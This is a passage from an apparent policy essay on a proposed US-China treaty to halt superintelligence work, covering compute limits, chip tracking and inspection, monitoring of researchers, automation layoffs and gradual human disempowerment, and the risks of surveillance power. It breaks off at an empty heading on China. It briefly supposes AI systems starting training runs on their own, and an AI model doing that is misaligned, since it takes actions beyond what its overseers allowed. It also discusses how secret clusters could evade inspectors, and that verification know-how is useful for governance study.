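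Other proposals are more permissive. Belfield would not even require developers to notify their government below 10²⁶ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for controlling AI hardware, and the other three that name a limit would ban training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because better methods will make models of a given size more capable, and because they think too high a limit could be fatal.

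The middle band would cover even fairly small training runs. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take roughly a week to perform 10²² operations. If Brazil joined the agreement, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a model on 16 such chips for eight days would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from an American and a Chinese official at the site, either of whom could refuse. The university could use only techniques on an approved list.

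### Who decides and who enforces

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and they could later admit others. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

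The Council acts only by consensus, so each member can veto the agency's decisions. This protects both superpowers from being outvoted, but it also weakens the inspections. A country that suspects a secret project can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council must agree to make that call, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority votes to stop it.

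Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country check on the other with its own satellites and spies. The agency would also have to give both countries everything it learned. Inspectors would be stationed at every declared site, so the veto would matter mainly at undeclared sites, where a secret project is most likely to be.

Penalties begin with sanctions, visa bans and the surrender of AI hardware. If these fail, or there is no time to try them, the draft authorizes "Protective Actions", which would let any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project sabotage it through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The member would have to use no more force than necessary, explain its reasons publicly and stop when the threat was over. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

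The Council reviews each attack afterwards, but if it needs consensus to condemn one, the United States and China could each block a ruling against themselves. In practice, fear of what the other might do would be the main deterrent to cheating by either country. A government that had promised not to retaliate might break that promise after a missile strike destroyed its data centre. Scher and colleagues reply that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, so it is better to agree in advance on what justifies an attack.

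A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Countries that never joined would face the same threat. Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover every country because partial halts would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

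### Finding and tracking the chips

The agreement would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would need permission to move chips, and broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

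Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide chip monitoring into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and ensuring that registered chips are not used for forbidden purposes.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing chip industry and Taiwan's status make the task harder. Taiwan might have to accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

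Finding existing chips is much harder. Governments would compare owners' declarations with sales records, study satellite images and electricity use, and interview the technicians who build data centres. They would start with the largest clusters, because these could finish a forbidden training run soonest:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
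|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Probably challenging |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | Not attempted |

From the second row to the fifth, the deadline comes shortly before a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. Clusters with sizes between those listed would have more time than they needed to finish one. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register all their clusters. Under the appendix's schedule, registering the smallest is expected to take up to two years.

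The 16-chip limit has another gap. Sixteen unmonitored chips would need about two years to complete a banned training run, which is probably too long for most people to wait. But the limit on further training of older models is ten times lower, and the same chips could reach it in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues expect that the agency might have to lower the chip limit, perhaps to 8.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips might escape the search. Companies have made about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and public information links 15.7 million of them to an owner. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred secret clusters of 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

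According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, because a site that size needs unusually large cooling equipment. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. A government that tried to hide a cluster might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study based on public data, so intelligence agencies may do better.

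These problems help explain why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for hidden buildings. Tracking started today would not reveal where earlier chips went, but it would stop the number of missing chips from growing. Since chips wear out or become outdated within several years, the missing ones should matter less over time, as long as developers do not learn to do more with them.

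### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would also have to tell whether registered chips were training a new model or running an old one. The draft lets them post staff and cameras in data centres, measure electricity use and network traffic, and require devices that report on a chip's activity. They could also slow the connections between chips. With today's methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slow connections would make large training runs impractical while still letting customers use existing models.

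Another method is to account for the chips' time. The operator declares what each chip did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match and the declared work fills nearly all the available hours, too little time remains for a forbidden run.

The largest data centres are the easiest to find but the hardest to audit by accounting for chip-hours, because a banned run would use a smaller share of their capacity. A banned run takes about 280,000 chip-hours, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. To rule out a single banned run in that month, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of those hours. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.6 per cent.

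The draft requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes the problem solvable, since anyone can check that a data centre has no power. But a shutdown could be very expensive for the owner, and governments would probably resist one at a military site. The draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive facilities, but a rival would be especially worried about those sites.

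Much of the technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research, though they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing access at first, and expect developing secure monitoring devices inside the chips to take two to five years.

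Some partial solutions exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without requiring rivals to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still have to determine from the records whether the work was permitted. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on a simpler problem by checking that exported American chips are where the buyers say they are. It rates on-site inspection as established but invasive.

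The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines measures that might work at short notice, such as limiting the connections between chips, periodically erasing a cluster's memory, and recomputing a sample of its outputs. Its author knew of no prototype good enough for this use, and considered it an open question whether governments could quickly verify that chips were only running existing models.

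### Why limits on chips are not enough

Even perfect control of chips would not hold AI at its present level, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a capability that now takes a 16-chip cluster would take about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. By then the hardware needed would cost about $18,500 at the same prices, down from $500,000.

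A breakthrough could speed this up. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is thought to have cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Meta model that took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but there would still be a gap even if those figures were considerably wrong.

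A limit on chips might also slow research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated, from the original papers, how much computing it took to develop 36 improvements in training methods used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit of 8 H100s per developer would have prevented only about half of them. A quarter required almost no computation, though some of these needed many chips for a short time.

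The transformer was among the advances that took the least computing power to develop. Its inventors used eight older chips with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100, and 16 H100s could repeat all the experiments in their paper in under an hour. Any limit on chips loose enough to spare ordinary businesses would have allowed this work.

Barnett's estimate of one half is rough. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at larger scale, so the research took more computation than they report. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. Barnett also had no data on methods that companies keep secret. Among improvements that needed significant computation, the amount required was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, a typical one in 2028 will require around 1,000 H100s. Limits on chips would then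 slow research more, and secret projects would be easier to notice.

The draft would therefore also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips and the development of methods for training models outside monitored sites. Members could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

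The boundary between the two categories would be hard to draw. A biologist who found a much cheaper way to train a model of proteins might also have found a cheaper way to train any model. A division of the agency would decide such cases and could redraw the boundary as the field changed, subject to the Council's veto.

### Monitoring researchers

A ban on research requires some way to find out what researchers are doing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes 28 mechanisms that governments might use, without deciding which research they should ban. He divides them into four groups:

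| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, polygraphs, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, monitoring software on work devices, approval of research plans and publications |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training methods, monitoring of what users ask and what models answer, lists of approved models |
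| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of AI that can do AI research |

Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. A government could offer informants money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone working on a secret superintelligence project may also report it because they come to believe it could kill them.

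Other mechanisms are more intrusive or less reliable. Police could pose as recruiters for an illegal project and arrest researchers who agreed to join. International inspectors could search homes and computers, perhaps with a warrant from a judge the host country had accepted. The list also includes polygraphs, though scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool. Scher thinks a weak signal could still help investigators decide where to look. But it would also put many innocent people under suspicion.

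For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, so foreign inspectors would not see its trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had fooled the reviewing system. Full-time auditors could also work at the company, much like the resident inspectors American nuclear plants have had since 1978. If these measures were not enough, researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their own phones, on computers that recorded their activity.

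Another check relies on the fact that ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones. A secret group with a few chips might discover a better training method but need a large cluster to test or use it. If every large cluster is monitored, reviewers can look for unfamiliar methods. Finding one would suggest that someone had been doing banned research, even if nobody had found the laboratory. This check would not catch a group with its own large hidden data centre.

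Many researchers would presumably obey the law without any of this. Scher guesses that a ban backed by criminal penalties would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether researchers believe their government intends to enforce the ban. A government that secretly wanted the research done could protect and pay the people who did it.

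Scher warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The paper proposing the draft treaty acknowledges a similar danger but argues that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Some of the mechanisms are much easier to abuse than others. A whistleblower hotline gives officials little power, while software that records everything a scientist types could be useful to a government for many purposes besides AI safety.

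### Putting inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could begin a slowdown without waiting for better technology. Under its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors would mainly need access to those records.

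Inspectors with this much access could enforce more precise rules than a limit on FLOP. They could check how much computing power a company devoted to automated AI research, stop AI systems from starting training runs on their own, or allow training for medicine but not for programming. AI Frontiers presents this as a way to slow AI down rather than halt it for decades.

The obvious objection is that each country would hand its companies' secrets to a rival. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies are so poorly protected that a determined state can steal their secrets anyway. This is a fair point about training methods that dozens of employees already discuss openly, but it is less convincing for military work, or for weaknesses in a company's defences that inspectors would notice and spies might not. And if companies improved their security, as they would need to to keep dangerous models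 from terrorists, inspections would again give rivals valuable secrets.

Whole-Lab Inspection also works only in laboratories that inspectors know about. To find the others, AI Frontiers would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, then check satellite images and electricity use. These checks could miss the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be untraceable. Still, a secret project could be much smaller than the declared ones, in which case inspections might slow the race considerably without stopping every violation.

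Interest in such measures grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to develop the means to control the pace of automated AI research through international cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. IFP, an American think tank, recommends in a report that Washington use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Chinese and Western researchers, examined what the two countries could and could not verify together.

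The public may be more willing than governments to slow AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll published in October in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But people who want slower progress would not necessarily accept Chinese inspectors in California, and the poll does not show how many would.

### How surveillance grows as forbidden work becomes cheaper

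The number of people the authorities would have to monitor depends on who is able to break the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups. Suppose everyone in a group has a one-day interview each year, and each interviewer works 220 days:

| Group | People | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 | 23 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 | 320 |
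| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 4,500 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million | 45,000 |

The last population figure is illustrative, because Scher and colleagues give only a range, from single-digit millions to tens of millions. Scher's later study gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier research. A few hundred interviewers could interview that many, so a ban introduced while the work still required rare skills and expensive equipment could leave nearly everyone else alone. If the work needed only a good programmer and a desktop computer, the authorities would have to watch millions of people who had never thought of building superintelligence.

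The hardware search would grow in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts in a year. Covering every site above 0.1 megawatts would take a much larger force, and many ordinary commercial buildings use as much electricity as the smallest of these data centres.

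Clusters of 8 H100s, which are enough for about half the improvements Barnett studied, are even harder to find, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Their owners would not have to report them because they fall below the draft's registration limit. Since the agreement could not cover every computer researchers might use, it would rely on monitoring the researchers themselves.

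Monitoring researchers becomes less useful as AI systems take over the research. By 2026 they were doing a growing share of it at the leading companies, and Scher expects them to do much or all of it by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need computers but hardly any experts. It would have fewer potential whistleblowers, and interviewing every known researcher might reveal nothing. This is why Scher regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem.

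Monitoring would have to shift from people to machines. Chips might run only approved models, or software might check everything AI systems were asked to do and everything they produced for signs of banned research. Scher notes that there are fewer moral and legal objections to closely monitoring an AI system than to monitoring a person, which is true when the system is running alone in a laboratory. But the public uses many AI systems, and software that monitored those would also read people's requests. If it wrongly flagged one request in 100,000, it would flag 10,000 innocent requests in every billion.

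Companies already screen requests for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon, so this would extend an existing practice. But it would have to cover nearly every computer able to run such a model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft that existing AI could not yet contribute much to building superintelligence, and warned that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, if governments waited until it could.

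They also doubt that anyone could monitor home computers if those became powerful enough to be dangerous, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. So they propose restricting research early enough that such monitoring is never needed.

The longer the halt lasts, the better the restrictions would need to work. At the recent rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so in about two and a half years one H100 could do what the 16-chip limit allows today. To delay that for ten years, the restrictions would have to keep the annual fall below about 24 per cent, or below 13 per cent for a twenty-year delay.

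## Diffuse AI harms that no single actor causes

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would stop developers from training larger models, but people could keep using most existing ones. Companies could go on replacing staff with these models, and officials could go on letting them make decisions. These choices are usually legal and often sensible, but some researchers fear that millions of them could together leave people with little influence over the economy or their own governments. This resembles a Type-2b vulnerability, in which very many actors each do a little damage.

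### The price of restraint

In Bostrom's Type-2b example, a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half of humanity into acts that together devastate civilization. For someone who earns $30,000 a year, that is less than $300. A person who refuses gives up this money but removes only one of the roughly four billion acts needed to cause the disaster, so refusing makes almost no difference to whether it happens.

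If greater altruism doubled that threshold to 2 per cent, it would help only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. If the saving could be anything from 0.01 to 100 per cent, with each tenfold range equally likely, this would happen about 7.5 per cent of the time. Bostrom adds in a note that a small increase in benevolence might still help indirectly, by making people more willing to support stronger institutions.

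With AI, the private gain may be far above 2 per cent. If an AI system does a worker's job for 30 per cent of the wage, the employer saves the other 70 per cent. Few employers would give that up to avoid contributing slightly to a distant harm, and those who did might lose business to competitors who used the AI system.

### Why companies might replace too many workers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) work out in *The AI Layoff Trap* how such savings could leave everyone worse off, including the employers. They start from the fact that workers are also customers. A company that lays people off keeps all the wages it saves, but its competitors bear most of the resulting lost sales.

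In their model, N identical companies each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the company s but reduces spending on the industry's products by ℓ. This loss equals the income that the laid-off worker fails to recover from a new job or benefits, multiplied by the share of income that workers spend on those products. Each company bears only 1/N of the loss, so it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, where k measures how quickly the remaining tasks become harder to automate. The companies would earn the most in total if each automated only (s − ℓ)/k.

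Suppose AI costs 30 per cent as much as a worker, laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. With the wage and k both set at 1, the formulas give:

| Companies | Tasks automated | Gain in profit, as a share of the original wage bill | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.6% | 37% |
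| 7 | 65% | 1.6% | 46% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 49% |

A single company bears the whole loss of demand caused by its automation, so it stops automating at the level that maximizes the industry's profits. Seven companies automate more than this and lose almost three-quarters of the profit they could have gained from automation, and a very large number of companies lose all of it. They foresee the loss but still automate at the higher rate because it is the most profitable choice for each company whatever the others do. Fewer competitors cause less harm, as in most versions of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, so reducing this harm can conflict with preventing monopoly.

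Some companies that cut jobs because of AI expect others to do the same. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. This is good evidence of the incentive to cut jobs, but it doesn't show that the cuts reduce other companies' sales.

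The result also depends on laid-off workers earning less afterwards. If they moved to better-paid jobs, each layoff would increase demand, and companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely for now because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses, though they accept that earlier technologies often raised wages in the end. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect AI to change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs, and think it is very hard to know which occupations will do well. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and the problem shrinks if they spend some.

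### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and obey most laws voluntarily. People also exert influence deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but a strike achieves little if the employer does not need the strikers.

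Competition could erode human influence without anyone intending it. A company whose managers check every decision an AI system makes will be slower than a rival that lets the system act alone. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. Students may stop training for work they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer people able to do it. Governments that rely on human officials may fall behind those that use AI instead.

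The same could happen outside work, where people may come to prefer AI companions, advisers and entertainers because they are patient, cheap and always available. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than before but little power in the countries around them.

AI could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while losing influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Prosperity could hide relative disempowerment for a long time, and absolute disempowerment could follow once people could no longer prevent it.

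Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to interpret the trend, organize against it and come into conflict over it, which might slow, split or reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Resistance would probably work best early, while employers and governments still needed the people resisting.

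### Where the comparison with Type-2b fails

These harms fit the structure of Type-2b well, since many actors follow ordinary incentives and one actor's restraint changes little. But the harm might never reach what Bostrom calls devastation. Relative disempowerment could happen during rapid economic growth and without any deaths. Even in the layoff model, production does not collapse. In its basic version, companies produce exactly as much as before, because AI does the work of the people they dismiss. Workers lose nearly half their income in the worst case, but that is different from world GDP falling by half.

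Some gradual scenarios end in devastation. Jedlička discusses one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses. Bostrom also mentions a version of his hypothesis that replaces devastation with existential catastrophe, which includes any permanent ruin of humanity's potential. Permanent disempowerment could count as such a catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably.

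However, it is hard to show that such harms would disempower people permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing over decisions does not by itself do this, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the rules. A company that automates its accounts can hire accountants again, but going back would be much harder if nobody had trained as an accountant for thirty years and every supplier's systems dealt only with other machines.

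Damaging acts are also harder to identify with AI than in Bostrom's example of worse global warming, where every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the problem. Replacing a worker with AI may do harm or good, depending on what the worker does next. A hospital that lets an AI system read scans may save lives while making its doctors less practised at reading them.

People are also nowhere near agreeing on what to forbid. Bostrom's case for preventive policing covers acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. Many people who fear for their jobs also use AI at work, and would not want the police to stop them. Using preventive policing against automation would go well beyond what his argument supports.

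### Taxes and rules instead of cameras

Police can stop an attack by finding the attacker, but a gradual loss of control has many causes and no single defining event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that much of the response therefore has to come later, by shaping how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it imposes on other companies. In the example with seven companies, the tax would be 30 per cent of the wage, and automation would fall from 65 to 35 per cent of tasks. The government would need to know roughly how much each company had automated, which it could estimate from payroll records, purchases of AI services and audits, without monitoring individuals.

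The tax does not have to be exact. In the model, lost profit grows with the square of excess automation, so a tax at half the right rate would still prevent three-quarters of the loss. A tax collector who misses some automation still reduces the harm, whereas a surveillance system meant to stop a deadly pathogen may fail completely if it misses one attacker.

Some popular alternatives could help people who lose their jobs, but companies would still automate too much. A universal basic income adds the same amount to demand however much a company automates. A tax on profits takes the same proportion at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same.

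Liability is useful when someone can trace a harm to a decision. If a bank's AI system wrongly refused a customer a loan, the bank could compensate her. But a worker cannot show which of a thousand companies' layoffs reduced demand for her employer's products, and a voter has no one to sue when the government has less reason to listen to him.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest countering the loss of human control over decisions by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. Officials could technically comply with an oversight rule by approving every AI recommendation without reading it. A neck-worn camera would show that an official had looked at the screen, but not that she had thought about what it showed. An auditor might learn more by checking how often officials overruled the system and whether they could explain their decisions.

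Ordinary regulation depends on seeing the harm in time. Bostrom imagines a form of global warming in which gases build up with little visible effect until temperatures suddenly shoot up. AI could follow a similar course. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking measures like AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. In their simple projection, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so a government that waited for wages to fall might act too late. Collecting these statistics requires access to company records, which is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone.

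A country may hesitate to act alone because taxes and oversight rules raise its companies' costs. If only some countries adopted such measures, the strongest economies might end up in those whose people had lost the most influence. Bostrom wants global governance to prevent this kind of free riding, but governments could start with much milder tools than those needed to stop a secret superintelligence project. They could put tariffs on goods from countries without an automation tax, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined.

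International taxation offers a more recent precedent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a plan from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to limit tax competition by setting a minimum rate for large multinational companies. More than 130 countries agreed on 15 per cent in 2021, but the United States later got its multinationals exempted from the main rules. The tax also falls on profits, so according to the layoff model it would raise money without reducing automation. A minimum automation tax would need a separate agreement, and the countries with the leading AI companies would have the most reason to refuse.

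### Depending on the state

Taxing AI and paying the proceeds to citizens could deepen the problem it was meant to solve. Governments now raise much of their revenue from people's earnings, which gives them a reason to keep people productive and reasonably content. If most revenue came from AI companies and most people lived on benefits, the government would need its citizens less and could threaten their incomes, while they would have lost economic influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

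Preventive policing would make this dependence more dangerous. A government that paid everyone's income and could also track everyone's movements could easily identify and punish critics. If AI had also replaced many of its police and soldiers, the government would need public support even less.

States that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live fairly well but have little say in government. These two countries are closer to examples of relative disempowerment. Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy when it discovered a major oil field in 1969, and remains one.

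But a weak state would leave people dependent on companies instead. In 2021 the Australian government proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the two sides reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the dispute to show how hard it can be to regulate such companies. A government that could not make them disclose their records could not tax automation, pay for retraining or enforce rules on oversight.

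Bostrom suggests in a note that even if rulers no longer need their people, automation might create so much wealth that a small fraction of national income could give every citizen a high standard of living. This makes mass poverty less likely, but it gives citizens no way to object if the ruler stops paying.

The reply that only a capable state can tax and regulate is a convincing argument for state power over companies, but it does not justify the same degree of power over individuals. A tax inspector needs to see a company's payroll, but not its employees' private conversations. Even if the two powers were kept separate, the government would still depend on AI revenue.

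That dependence could be temporary if people found other work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the automation tax on retraining. If retraining led to well-paid jobs, each layoff would do less harm, so the government could lower the tax and again rely mainly on people's earnings. This works only while there are enough jobs that people do better or more cheaply than AI. If those jobs disappeared, the tax and the benefits would become permanent, and citizens would have to rely on rights they had secured while the government still needed their work. *Position* therefore argues for passing the tax early, before governments lose their reason to care about the people it is supposed to help.

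## How the enforcing body could gain lasting, unchecked power

A government that no longer needs its citizens' work still needs people to carry out its orders. An enforcer of AI safety would need inspectors, analysts and perhaps soldiers, some of whom might refuse orders if it abused its powers. Other states could oppose it, courts could rule against it, and voters could replace its leaders. Stronger surveillance and global governance could weaken each of these checks, and AI could weaken them further.

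Surveillance and global governance could also do harm without anyone seizing power. Bostrom notes that an intolerant majority could use ubiquitous surveillance to impose its views on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer rely on anonymity. People who thought everything they did was on record might become cautious and conventional. A global institution would also be more remote than a national government, so people might see it as less legitimate, and it could become sluggish or drift from the public interest.

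The graver danger is that a small group gains control that nobody can take back. It might turn surveillance on its opponents, capture a world authority, exempt itself from the rules it enforces, or become one of the few developers that safety rules allow to keep building AI.

### Surveillance turned on opponents

A system that can stop almost any secret plot can also stop people from organizing against the government. Cameras that record someone building a bomb also record who meets an opposition candidate and what a source tells a journalist. Officials could switch from one use to the other by changing the software's instructions, without any new equipment.

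Bostrom calls a system that could support a dictatorship as soon as someone switched it on "turnkey totalitarianism". He accepts that building one is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. Suppose a new government takes office every five years, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being willing to misuse the system. The chance that at least one is willing is about 18 per cent over 50 years and 33 per cent over a century. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but the risk would grow for as long as the system existed.

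A standby system would also give opponents less warning. A government that wanted to put a camera around everyone's neck would normally need years, which would give people time to protest, go to court or vote it out. If an earlier government had already built the system for a good reason, people might have only days to respond. Bostrom adds in a note that even a system that worked exactly as intended might inspire others without the same democratic safeguards.

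In the United States, a surveillance power expanded beyond its purpose without anyone plotting to seize control. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. The collected data also includes messages Americans exchange with those foreigners, and Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents searched it for information about Americans.

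In May 2023 the government released a surveillance court's opinion that described more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI agents had looked up 133 people arrested in connection with protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI blamed much of the problem on agents misunderstanding the rules.

The FBI then tightened its procedures. By the government's count, searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021, more than half of them from one hacking investigation, to about 57,000 two years later. But a proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in 2024, when the House of Representatives split 212 to 212. The improvement therefore depended largely on the FBI's own procedures, which a later director could loosen.

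Democracies can also give up surveillance powers altogether. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure, and police were still routinely demanding them from motorists in 1950, when a driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. Judges criticized the police practice the following year, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

Strong states can remain accountable for decades. Denmark has given every resident a number in a central register since 1968 and collects more than 40 per cent of GDP in tax, yet it regularly ranks among the world's most democratic countries. But Danes can plan a campaign against their government without officials listening, and people under the High-tech Panopticon could not count on being able to do so.

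Surveillance might protect a democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that it could expose coup plotters as well as terrorists. This depends on the people running the surveillance being loyal to the constitution, because plotters who controlled it could use it to find anyone who might stop them.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

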